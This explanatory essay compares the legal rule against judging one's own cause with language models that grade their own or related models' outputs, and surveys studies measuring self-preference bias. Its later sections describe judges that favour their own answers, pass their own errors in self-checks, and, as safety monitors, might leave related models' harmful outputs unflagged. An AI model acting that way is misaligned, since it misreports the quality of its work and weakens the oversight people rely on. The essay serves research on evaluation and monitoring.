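# The rule against being judge in one's own cause, applied to AI systems that evaluate themselves

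## What is the rule, and how do AI systems come to grade themselves?

*Nemo iudex in causa sua*, Latin for "no one is judge in his own cause", is a legal rule that forbids anyone to decide a case in which they have a stake. Courts treat it as a basic requirement of a fair hearing. A judge with such a stake has to withdraw, which is called recusal. If the judge sits anyway, a higher court can set the decision aside without proof that it was wrong. The rule has exceptions, such as when every available judge has the same conflict, but its core has changed little since the late Roman Empire.

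AI developers build a great deal of judging into their work and use language models for much of it. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write text in reply to a request, and it can also mark answers. The model that marks an answer often also wrote it, or comes from the same developer as the model that did. A human judge in that position would have to stand down. Whether a model should too, when it has no salary and owns no shares, depends on the purpose of the rule and on what the marking involves.

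### From Rome to the College of Physicians

The emperors Valens, Gratian and Valentinian laid down the rule in a general law addressed to Gracchus, the prefect of the city of Rome. *The Enactments of Justinian* (Scott, 1932) dates the law to 378, though other accounts give 376. It forbade anyone to judge his own case or interpret the law for himself, on the ground that such a power would be very unjust. In the sixth century, Justinian's compilers gave the rule its own title in the Code (3.5.1). The Digest, their companion collection of extracts from the jurists, applies it to a judge whom one of the litigants has made his heir (5.1.17). The parties then need a different judge, because "it is unfair to make someone judge in his own affairs" (translation quoted in Orth, 2023, *The Right to an Impartial Judge and "Involuntary Recusal"*).

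Justinian went further in 530. A law that Scott also translates allowed a party to reject a judge they thought open to suspicion, but only before the case began. The two sides then had to choose arbitrators. Justinian said he wanted lawsuits to proceed without any suspicion of unfairness.

English lawyers reached a similar position through particular cases. Orth recounts that in the fifteenth century Sir Thomas Littleton considered a manor where custom let the lord seize any cattle that strayed onto his land and keep them until the owner paid whatever damages the lord named. Littleton thought the custom against reason, since the lord could demand a hundred pounds for a halfpenny's worth of damage. The legal historian Yale (2009), in *Iudex in Propria Causa*, finds the underlying idea in the earliest writers on English law, who held that proper judgement requires three distinct persons: a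 plaintiff, a defendant and a judge.

The College of Physicians licensed doctors in London under its charter, and anyone who practised there for a month without a licence forfeited five pounds, half to the King and half to the College. Thomas Bonham, a Cambridge doctor of medicine, practised without one. The College's disciplinary officers, the censors, examined him, found him unfit, fined him and, when he carried on, had him imprisoned. Bonham sued for false imprisonment and won in 1610, in *Dr. Bonham's Case*. Sir Edward Coke, the Chief Justice who heard the case, objected that the censors could not at once be judges who gave sentence, officers who issued the summons and parties who took half of the forfeiture. He supported this with the maxim that no one ought to be a judge in his own cause.

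The maxim played a smaller part in the case than its fame suggests. It appears in the fourth of five reasons for reading the charter narrowly, and later lawyers argued more about Coke's next remark, that an unreasonable Act of Parliament could be held void under the common law. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century commentator, rejected that view. But the facts of the case are a good model for what follows. The College set the standard, applied it and collected money when it found someone guilty. A conviction also kept a competitor out of London practice, which may have been worth more to the College's members than two pounds ten shillings.

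### Three tests, none of which needs proof of bias

Modern courts apply the rule through several tests. Lord Browne-Wilkinson (1999) drew the main English distinction when the House of Lords set aside its own ruling on the extradition of Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile. A judge who is a party to the case, or who has a financial or property interest in its outcome, is disqualified automatically. If a judge has no such interest but something else, such as a friendship with one side, raises a suspicion of bias, a court has to look at the circumstances.

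The standard example of automatic disqualification is *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852). Lord Cottenham, then Lord Chancellor, had upheld an order in favour of a canal company against a landowner named William Dimes. Cottenham owned shares in the company worth several thousand pounds, according to the summary in vLex's *Dimes v. Grand Junction Canal*. Dimes did not know about the shares, and Cottenham had apparently forgotten them. The House of Lords still reversed the decree. As Browne-Wilkinson pointed out, it did not ask whether a reasonable person would have thought Cottenham biased, or how he had come to sit. Cottenham can hardly have been swayed by shares he had forgotten, so *Dimes* shows clearly that the rule does not depend on the judge's actual state of mind. One of the speeches, quoted in *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal and others*, said the case should teach lower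 tribunals to avoid even the appearance of being influenced by a personal interest.

American courts require a somewhat larger stake. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor tried people without a jury for possessing alcohol during Prohibition. He received extra pay from the fines only when he convicted, and the village treasury also took a share. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process rules out a judge with a "direct, personal, substantial, pecuniary interest" in the result. It granted that many mayors would not let twelve dollars affect their judgement. But as *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009, Justia) retells it, the Court objected to the arrangement because it could tempt the average man in the judge's seat, whether or not this mayor was honest.

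Apparent bias covers circumstances that would lead a fair and informed observer to suspect bias, whether or not there is any. The most quoted authority is *R v Sussex Justices* (1924). Magistrates had convicted a motorcyclist called McCarthy of dangerous driving after a collision. Their acting clerk, who withdrew with them while they considered the verdict, belonged to the firm of solicitors pursuing McCarthy for damages over the same collision. The magistrates swore they had not consulted him, and nobody disputed it. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, quashed the conviction anyway, because justice must "manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done".

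Courts have differed over whose view of bias matters. For a while English courts, following *R v Gough* (1993), asked whether the court itself saw a real danger of bias. Courts in Australia, Canada and New Zealand asked instead whether a fair-minded member of the public would reasonably suspect it. In *Porter v Magill* (2001) the House of Lords adopted a test close to the second approach. Westminster City Council had sold houses at a discount that cost it £31 million, and an auditor concluded that Shirley Porter, who led the council, had engaged in wilful misconduct and should repay the money. He had also given a press conference while still investigating, which Porter took as a sign of bias. Oxford University Press' *Impartiality and independence* reports Lord Hope's view that a court should ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer, knowing the facts, would see "a real possibility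 that the tribunal was biased". Cooper (2007), in *When not to sit*, presents this to tribunal members as the key test for any challenge alleging bias.

Porter lost on this point. Mondaq's *The Westminster District Audit Case* records that Lord Hope called the press conference an "error of judgment" that fell short of apparent bias. The imaginary observer therefore knows the context and does not infer bias from every lapse. The observer looks for a real possibility of bias, which is less than a probability but much more than a hunch.

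*Caperton v. Massey* (2009) supplied the third test, an objectively high probability of bias. A West Virginia jury had awarded Hugh Caperton $50 million against the coal company A. T. Massey. Before the appeal, the state held an election for a seat on the court that would hear it. Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent $3 million supporting the challenger, Brent Benjamin. That was more than all Benjamin's other supporters combined and three times what his own campaign committee spent. Benjamin won with 53.3% of the vote. Caperton asked him three times to step aside, and he refused each time. The court twice threw out the award by three votes to two, with Benjamin in the majority.

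The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that Benjamin should have withdrawn. It asked whether the average judge in his position was likely to be neutral, or whether the probability of actual bias was too high for the Constitution to tolerate. The Court did not find that Benjamin was biased, and Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, did not question his sincere report that he had searched his motives and found nothing improper. Kennedy also extended the old maxim, writing that similar fears arise when a man chooses the judge in his own cause without the other side's consent.

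Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that a standard of "probability" gave judges too little guidance. He had a point, since the majority put no figure on how much probability is too much. Kennedy replied that the facts were extreme and that most disputes would never reach the constitutional test, because nearly every state already had a stricter code of conduct requiring judges to avoid even the appearance of impropriety. *Caperton* therefore sets only a minimum, and a judge who meets it may still have to withdraw under local rules.

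### Why courts do not wait for proof

The oldest justification for the rule is that self-interest distorts judgement. James Madison wrote in *The Federalist* that a man's interest would certainly bias his judgement and might well corrupt his integrity. That explains the cases of the canal shares and the mayor's twelve dollars well enough.

The *Caperton* opinion helps explain why an honest judge's word counts for so little. Kennedy quoted the American judge Benjamin Cardozo on how hard judges find it to describe the way they decide cases. Judges who examine their own motives may discover that what seemed to control a decision was not the real reason for it, or they may fail to notice this. An appeal court cannot easily check this private inquiry. Kennedy wrote in the opinion, available on Justia, that without objective rules there may be no adequate protection against a judge who simply misreads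 the real motives behind a decision. On this view, the rule guards against partiality that judges cannot see in themselves, so it applies even when they are sincere.

The remaining justification is that the people affected by a verdict need to be able to trust it. In the later case of *Davidson v Scottish Ministers*, reproduced on judy.legal, the House of Lords held that tribunals must both be impartial and appear so, to keep the confidence of the parties and the public. Even a correct verdict from a compromised judge fails to do this if the loser has good reason to doubt it.

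These justifications do not apply equally well to machines. Self-interest requires a judge that has interests, but hidden partiality requires only a bias that the judge fails to detect, which a computer program can have without wanting anything. Bias is also easier to test for in a machine. Courts relied on appearances and probabilities partly because nobody can rerun a trial a thousand times under a different judge and count the verdicts. Anyone with access to a language model and a modest budget can repeat an evaluation that many times with a different judge and count the results.

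### What a language-model judge does

A language-model judge is a language model that scores, ranks or checks the outputs of language models. The technical literature calls this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". A developer writes a request that contains the original question, one or more answers, and instructions for marking them. The model replies with a verdict, usually with reasons, and a short script extracts the verdict and adds it to a tally.

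Developers turned to AI grading because many of the tasks people now give language models have no answer key. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it cannot look up whether a letter of condolence is tactful or a summary is fair. Older automatic methods counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer, which penalised good replies that were worded differently. Human readers do much better, but they are slow and cost money.

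Suppose a developer wants to compare twenty versions of a model on 500 open-ended questions, which makes 10,000 answers to grade. A person who spends three minutes on each will need 500 hours, or about twelve and a half working weeks, and the developer will want to repeat the comparison after the next change to the training. A language model can grade the answers in parallel in an afternoon, for a small fraction of the wages. Training can require millions of verdicts, which is too many for people to do more than check samples.

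The readers on a human panel have different biases, which partly cancel out. A single model grading 10,000 answers applies the same biases to all of them, so averaging over more questions will not remove those biases.

How much room there is for bias depends on how the developer asks the question. For example, a shop cuts the price of an £80 coat by 25% and later raises the new price by 25%. A customer asks what the coat costs now and why it is not £80 again. Answer A gives the price, £75, in one short sentence. Answer B also gives £75, then explains over four sentences that the cut took off £20 but the rise, calculated on £60, added back only £15. A judge might mark the two answers as follows.

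| Format | What the judge receives | A possible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The question and both answers, with an instruction to pick the better | B |
| Direct scoring | The question and one answer at a time, with a scale from 1 to 10 | A: 6; B: 8 |
| Rubric | The question, one answer at a time, and a list of criteria: correct price; explains why; no more than two sentences | A: met, not met, met; B: met, met, not met |

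In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers. This is the easiest format to use, because choosing between answers tends to be simpler than scoring them. But if one answer is shorter and the other explains more, a verdict of "A" or "B" doesn't show how the judge weighed brevity against explanation. A judge that wrote the shorter answer could favor brevity without saying anything false.

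Direct scoring rates each answer separately, so a developer can add a new model to the list without rerunning every comparison. But no fixed standard separates a 6 from a 7, and a judge that favors a familiar style can add a point here and there without any single score looking wrong.

A rubric is a list of criteria that the judge scores one by one or marks as met or not met. This leaves less to the judge's taste on each item, but the result still depends on which criteria somebody chose and how they weighted them. In the example, the rubric turns B's clear win into a tie at two criteria each. Its rule against a third sentence is arguably a bad one if the customer asked for an explanation, but even a perfectly impartial judge would apply it.

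Small biases add up when developers turn verdicts into rankings. A common method for pairwise results is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor *i* a strength *s*ᵢ and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). Suppose two AI models are equally good, and a fair judge would split 100 contests between them 50 to 50. If one of them is the judge and awards itself five contests it should have lost, the tally becomes 55 to 45. Its estimated strength is then about 1.22 times its rival's (55 divided by 45). Those five contests may all have been close enough that either verdict would have looked reasonable to a person checking them.

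### Where judge and judged coincide

Judge and author overlap most directly when a model grades its own answer. They overlap less directly when they belong to the same model family, such as the larger and smaller versions of one developer's release. Models in a family often share training data, and a developer may train the smaller model on text the larger one wrote. A judge that did not write the answer can therefore still be closely related to the model that did. An English court would recognise this concern, since the clerk in *Sussex Justices* had no part in the collision but belonged to the firm acting against the defendant in a related civil claim.

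This happens most publicly in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks whose results developers quote when they release a model. For open-ended tasks, the organisers commonly use one strong model to mark every entrant. People also most want to see strong models ranked, so the judge, or another model from the same family, is frequently one of the entrants. A company that runs the comparison itself may both build one of the competitors and select the judge. Kennedy's remark about a man who chooses the judge in his own cause fits that arrangement better than *Dimes* does.

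In training, unlike in benchmarking, a judge's scores change the model. In a common procedure, the model produces several answers to the same question, a judge scores them, and the scores serve as rewards for adjusting the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Some developers use a copy of the model being trained, or an earlier version of it, as the judge because they don't have to build a separate one. If that judge overrates some habit of its own, such as a confident tone, the training strengthens the habit, and the next round begins with a model that has more of it.

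In self-correction, a model drafts an answer, reads it over, and then either revises it or declares it finished. Models that carry out long tasks on their own do this constantly, when they decide whether a program they wrote works or whether a search has turned up enough. There is no rival answer to compare, and really only one of Yale's three persons. The greater risk is that the model passes a mistake another reader would have caught, rather than that it ranks itself above somebody else.

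Developers use the same technique to assess safety, where the stakes are higher. Before releasing a model, a developer may have a language-model judge read thousands of the model's conversations for dangerous advice or deception. After release, a judge may monitor the model's actions and flag suspicious ones for a person to review. The obvious candidate for either job is the developer's own best model, which may be the model under assessment or its immediate predecessor. On a benchmark, a judge that is too lenient toward related models inflates their rankings. In a safety assessment, the same leniency would leave a harmful answer unflagged, and people might never find it because they usually look only at what the judge flags.

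## How can bias be told from a correct judgement that one's own work is better?

A model's preference for its own answers is often justified, although all of these worries assume that it isn't. If a strong model and a weak one answer the same hundred questions, most of the strong model's answers will be better, and a fair judge will pick most of them. If the strong model is the judge, it will also pick most of them, and nobody can tell from the tally whether it was fair. A court can avoid this problem because it sets aside a disqualified judge's decision without asking whether the decision was right. A researcher measuring self-preference bias has to ask whether the model's choices were right, because the bias is only the part of self-preference that the quality of the answers does not justify. This requires a second opinion on quality, and most of the progress since 2023 has come from finding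 better ones.

### Why the early win rates settled nothing

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea to the field in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, calling it "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. They calculated the share of pairwise comparisons that each of six chatbots won, first with people as judges and then with language models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave itself one 25% higher.

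Zheng and colleagues did not treat these numbers as proof of bias. Both judges also favoured some models other than themselves, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The team concluded that it had too little data, and that the differences were too small, to say whether the bias existed. They added that a controlled experiment would be difficult, because it should change an answer's author without changing its quality, and rewriting an answer in another model's style tends to change both.

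Some later work dropped this caution. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists self-preference as a documented bias with a scale of "10-25%", a range that matches the two numbers from 2023. *Towards Reliable Generative AI-Driven Scaffolding* (2025), which tested AI-written study guidance for students, found that GPT-4-Turbo preferred its own guidance to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 76.7% of the time and called this a strong bias. But GPT-4-Turbo was the more capable model, so a fair judge might have done the same. Two other judges, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-Pro, favored GPT-4-Turbo's guidance by about 25 points less on average. This would be better evidence of bias if their own guidance had not also been in the competition.

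Human votes are a better reference, but an imperfect one. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's. However, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs. If they misjudged even a small share of all the pairs, GPT-4 could have been right to prefer its own answer in many of the other 278.

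### Questions with an answer key

The clearest check on a model's judgement of its own work is an answer key. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, 2025) used competition mathematics, factual multiple-choice questions, and short programs that a computer could run and check. The eleven judges came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Each judge answered the questions and then compared its answers with those of the same seven opponents. It saw every pair twice, in both orders, because many models favour whichever answer comes first. If the two verdicts contradicted each other, the team recorded a tie.

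The useful comparisons are those in which exactly one of the two answers is correct, because the judge's choice is then either right or wrong. Qwen2.5 72B, the largest judge, picked its own answer in 55% of all its mathematics comparisons. When it did so in a comparison with only one correct answer, it was right about 97% of the time. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the task. So most of the strong models' preference for their own answers was justified.

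Qwen2.5 72B did much worse when its own answer was wrong and its opponent's was right. It still picked its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on questions of fact. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker solver, picked its own answer in such cases only 30% of the time in mathematics.

A judge can be right in 97% of the votes it gives itself and still vote for itself in 86% of the cases where its answer is wrong, if it is seldom wrong. Suppose it has the correct answer in 95 contests and the wrong one in 5, and votes for itself in 90 of the 95 and 4 of the 5. About 96% of its votes for itself are deserved (90 out of 94), yet it has caught only one of its five mistakes. Which figure matters more depends on how the judge is used. In a ranking, the 4 undeserved votes make little difference. When a model checks its own work before handing it over, they are four of the five errors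 the check was meant to catch.

The 86% is less reliable than it looks, though. It averages seven rates, one for each opponent, and five of those are exactly 100%. A strong model rarely loses to a weak one, so some of these perfect scores are probably based on only a few questions. The rate against GPT-4o, the strongest opponent, was 53%.

### Questions without one

For open-ended work, which has no answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of three models from families other than those being compared: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The panel decided by majority which answer was better, and the paper calls these decisions gold judgements. It measures a judge's bias as the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them.

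Suppose a judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus a bonus *b* if the judge wrote it, and let *δ* be the quality of the judge's answer minus that of its rival. The chance that the judge picks its own answer then depends on *δ* + *b*, while the chance that a neutral judge picks the same answer depends on *δ* alone. Subtracting the neutral judge's rate of picking that answer from the first judge's rate removes most of the effect of quality and leaves a difference that rises and falls with *b*.

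Comparison with gold judges can reverse the apparent finding. In a contest with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, Llama gave them 50.0%, and the gold judges gave them 54.5%. Qwen if anything underrated its own answers, although the first two figures alone would suggest that it favoured them.

Small models showed far more bias than large ones. The version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters scored 41.7 points of bias, compared with 2.1 for the version with 14 billion. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues therefore recommended using larger models as judges.

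The gold judges are language models, and their verdicts matched those of human readers on only 74 of the 100 pairs the team checked. On those pairs, Llama 3.1 70B had a win rate of 66% according to the gold judges and 63% according to the human readers. With that much error in the reference, the method can detect a bias of 40 points but not one of 2 points. A 2-point gap could also easily be chance with 500 questions per test. Other researchers later reanalysed the data and found a different problem with the advice about large models.

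### Separating favour from leniency

Human scores avoid the circularity of using models to check models, but some judges score everybody's work higher than humans do. If a judge gives its own essay 9 and human readers give it 7, the judge might be favouring itself, or it might add two points to every essay it reads.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. In simplified form, their model is:

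judge's score = *a* + *β* × human score + *γ* (only if the judge wrote the answer)

Here *a* is the judge's general leniency, *β* is how closely its scores follow human ones, and *γ* is the bonus it gives its own work. The full version adds a bonus for models of the same family and an adjustment for each marking criterion. As an illustration, the team sets *a* to zero, *β* to 0.8 and *γ* to 0.25. If human readers give 0.5 to both the judge's own answer and another model's, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other.

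Researchers collected answers from nine models to 596 requests, 5,364 answers in all, and had three trained people score each one on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness. The same nine models then judged the answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the human scores justified, by a statistically significant margin. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mostly on faithfulness to the source text.

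The bonuses were small, but nearly all the average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and the difference of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the size of the bonus. A bias that would hardly matter when comparing a good model with a bad one can therefore determine which of two leading models ranks first.

The estimate depends on the accuracy of the human scores. If GPT-4o scores its own answers higher for a real strength that the human readers miss, the regression will count the difference as favouritism. All three readers gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Such measures tend to be low when nearly every answer gets a high mark. Spiliopoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with other models' scores in place of human ones, with a control for length, and without the two weakest models. The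 bonuses for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained each time, so they are probably real, though their exact size is less certain.

### Partial, or just wrong?

The regression compares how a judge treats its own answers with how it treats everyone else's, whereas the measures from the two Chen teams only count the undeserved votes a judge gives itself. Some of those votes may have nothing to do with who wrote the answer. A judge's wrong answers tend to be on questions that are hard for it, so it will also make mistakes when marking answers to those questions, no matter who wrote them.

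Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, set out to separate these errors from favouritism. They begin by defining bias as the share of votes a judge gives itself minus the share it deserves, and split it into two parts:

**Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)**

- *Acc*, short for accuracy, is the share of contests in which the judge's own answer really is the better one.
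- *LSP*, legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better.
- *ILSP*, illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse.

The first product is the share of contests in which the judge wrongly picks its own work, and the second is the share in which its work is better but it doesn't pick it. For a judge with an Acc of 0.6, an LSP of 0.9 and an ILSP of 0.4, the bias is (0.4 × 0.4) − (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.10. In 100 contests, this judge's work is better in 60. It picks its own work in 54 of those and in 16 of the other 40, for a total of 70 wins, 10 more than it should have.

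A judge that picks winners by tossing a coin has an LSP and an ILSP of 0.5. If its own answers deserve to win only one contest in ten, the formula gives it a large bias of (0.9 × 0.5) − (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.40, or 40 points, even though it doesn't favour its own answers. That is close to the 41.7 points that Zhi-Yuan Chen's team measured for the smallest Qwen model.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. They keep the question and the better answer, replace the judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one by another model, and have the same judge vote again. In the example above, the judge picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time. If it picks the other model's wrong answer 35% of the time, only 5 of the 40 percentage points come from the answer being its own, and 14 of its 16 undeserved wins would have gone to any equally wrong answer.

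### How much the control removes

The team reran four earlier studies with this control: the experiments by both Chen teams, work by Panickssery and colleagues on news summaries, and work by Mahbub and Feng on reading comprehension. The reruns covered 9 datasets, 16 models and 37,448 queries. The judges included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and many openly available models from 2024, so the exact numbers may not hold for current systems.

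According to the abstract, 51% of the initial findings remain statistically significant. Each finding covers one judge on one dataset. The main results table has 54 such pairs, and in 28 of them the judge still picked its own wrong answers significantly more often than other models' wrong answers. With 54 tests at the usual 5% threshold, two or three could be significant by chance even if no judge were biased, but many of the 28 cleared the threshold by a wide margin.

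The abstract calls the other headline figure, 89.6%, a possible reduction in measurement error. In the table, it corresponds to the average share of ILSP that disappears once the control rate is subtracted, leaving out the four pairs on news summaries. A judge that tossed a coin would have an ILSP of 50%, and the control should remove all of it. Much of what the control removes is therefore ordinary error that nobody should have counted as bias, and the figure does not mean that nine-tenths of a proven bias turned out to be false.

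The results for individual judges are more informative than the average. The middle column of figures below follows from the other two by subtraction.

| Judge | Task | Picks its own wrong or worse answer | Picks another model's | Surplus for its own, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Open-ended requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
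| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Questions of fact | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The smallest Qwen model chose almost at random, but Qwen2.5 72B picked its own wrong solutions in mathematics 20 points more often than other models' wrong solutions. This result rests on just 20 questions, because a strong model makes few mistakes to study.

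One proposed remedy is to have the judge reason in writing before its verdict. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had found that judges then passed fewer of their own errors. For Qwen2.5 7B in mathematics, the rate fell from 57% to 19%. But reasoning may well make a judge more accurate without making it more even-handed, since its effect was mixed once the control was applied. It cut Llama 3.3 70B's surplus on questions of fact from 23.3 points to 9.7, but raised Qwen2.5 14B's surplus in mathematics from below zero to 18.4.

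### Is the substitute answer really equal?

This method depends on the substitute being as bad as the answer it replaces. That is a fair assumption for a mathematics problem, where both answers are wrong. For a news summary, "equally bad" means only that both lost to the same competitor, and one may have lost by much more than the other. The row for GPT-4 looks like an example. Its substitutes came from large models released well after it, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, so it would be rash to conclude that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

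Roytburg and colleagues checked the matching in several ways. Judges with high win rates tended to get substitutes from models with high win rates (a correlation of 0.85). Leaving out substitutes from the judge's own family made little difference. If judges favoured those substitutes, including them would make the control rate too high and the surplus too low.

When a judge's own answer is wrong, a preference for its conclusion can look exactly like favour for its own work. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, the judge answered B and the substitute answered C. A judge that still works the problem out as B will prefer B to C whoever wrote it. One of the team's checks used only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge, so that just the explanation differed. Averaged over mathematics, questions of fact and programming, Qwen2.5 72B's surplus fell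 from 12.8 points to 7.9. Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5, and several smaller models showed no surplus in either comparison. Preference for a conclusion therefore explains part of the effect in one large model, but it can't explain all of it.

### What survives

In the 28 pairs that stay significant, the surplus ranges from 1 to 23 points and averages about 10. It appears in all six tests of translation and truthfulness, in 7 of 11 judges on questions of fact, 7 of 11 on programming, and only 2 of 11 on mathematics.

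The surplus also grows with model size, at least within the Qwen2.5 family. On questions of fact, it was 2.8 points for the model with 3 billion parameters and rose with each larger model, to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and then 19.3 points for the one with 72 billion. On open-ended requests, it was about zero or slightly negative for the three smallest models and reached 11.9 points for the 32-billion version. This weakens the earlier advice that larger judges are less biased. Small judges had looked biased because they marked badly. Although large judges mark much better, a larger share of the errors they still make in their own favour depends on the answer being theirs.

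A larger judge can still be the better choice for a ranking. If it should lose only one contest in ten, a surplus of 20 points gives it two extra wins in every hundred contests, which probably does less damage than a small judge's random errors. The same surplus is more serious when a model checks its own work for mistakes.

Recusal by itself removes only the errors caused by authorship. In the worked example, an outside judge would remove 2 of the 16 undeserved wins. The other 14 happened because the original judge didn't know the answer, and they will remain unless the new judge is better at the questions.

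## How strongly do recent models favour their own work?

Most of the judges in those reruns date from 2024. Three studies from 2026 tested newer models, and their results appear to conflict. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that all eight of its judges favoured their own medical answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) calculated that GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to overlook a failure in its own code than in an unrelated model's. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported that nine of its twenty judges were biased against their own work. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each team counted.

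### Eight models rank medical answers

Ansari's team at Stanford took 620 questions that practising American doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, an online platform for clinical questions. Eight models answered each question, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series. The same eight models then judged the answers. Each judge saw all eight answers to a question at once, in random order and without model names. It scored every answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked the eight from best to worst. Ties were not allowed in the ranking, which did not have to follow the scores.

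The main measure compares how different judges rank the same answer:

**Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the outside judges − rank from the answer's own judge**

If the seven outside judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is 5 − 2 = +3 places. All the judges rank the same text, so writing good answers doesn't by itself make a model look biased.

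The average bias was +1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). An answer can move at most seven places, so this is about a sixth of the full range. Adjusting for the order in which the judge saw the answers did not change the average. The bias varied little by medical specialty but a great deal by judge.

| Judge | Average place from outside judges | Average place from itself | Answer Rank Bias | Score for itself, compared with outside judges' | Share of rivals it ranks below itself |
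|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
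| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The two columns of average places are calculated from the bias and the win rate. They show that the other judges put GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in the middle, while Sol put its own answers near the top.

The last three columns often conflict. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, but ranked them above 93.7% of their rivals. Both can be true if Terra grades harshly overall. It gave its own answers about 3.7 out of 5, compared with about 4.4 from the outside judges, and presumably gave most rival answers less than 3.7. Qwen 3.5 122B scored its own answers 0.64 points higher than the outside judges did, but still ranked them above only 30.2% of rivals because they were among the weakest in the study.

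Claude Opus 5 has the highest win rate, but it also came first in 69.3% of all rankings. A win rate depends on the quality of a model's work as well as any favour it shows itself, and a difference in scores also depends on how strictly the model judges. Ansari and colleagues chose ranks as their main measure because ranks avoid both problems.

### A smaller effect in consultations

The same eight models also played the doctor in 200 cases from medical teaching, with a ninth model, Mistral Small 3.1, as the patient. Each conversation had eight turns, four from each model. The judges ranked the conversations after seeing two, four, six and eight turns.

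The average bias was about half as large as for single answers, between +0.53 and +0.62 places, with no clear trend as the conversations got longer. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias fell to +0.89 on average and Terra's to +0.84. The bias may have fallen because the patient produced half the turns, so less of the text was the judge's own, but the task, the instructions and the length of the replies also changed.

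Qwen 3.5 122B shows most clearly why the choice of measure matters. The judges collectively ranked it first after two turns and last after eight. Its win rate in its own rankings fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but its Answer Rank Bias fell only from +0.62 to +0.41, so the win rate, taken alone, would overstate how much its bias declined. It ranked its own consultations lower as they got worse relative to its rivals', but still higher than the outside judges did.

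### Were the outside judges right?

Answer Rank Bias corrects for differences in quality between answers, but not for differences in skill between judges. A judge that ranked at random would give its own answers an average rank of 4.5. If they deserved seventh place, it would seem to favour them by 2.5 places. Qwen 3.8 27B's answers have a rank of 7.0, so its small bias of +0.32 may be ordinary error. Mistakes by outside judges can only push the best answer down, so Claude Opus 5, at the top of the table, may deserve some of the extra place it gives itself.

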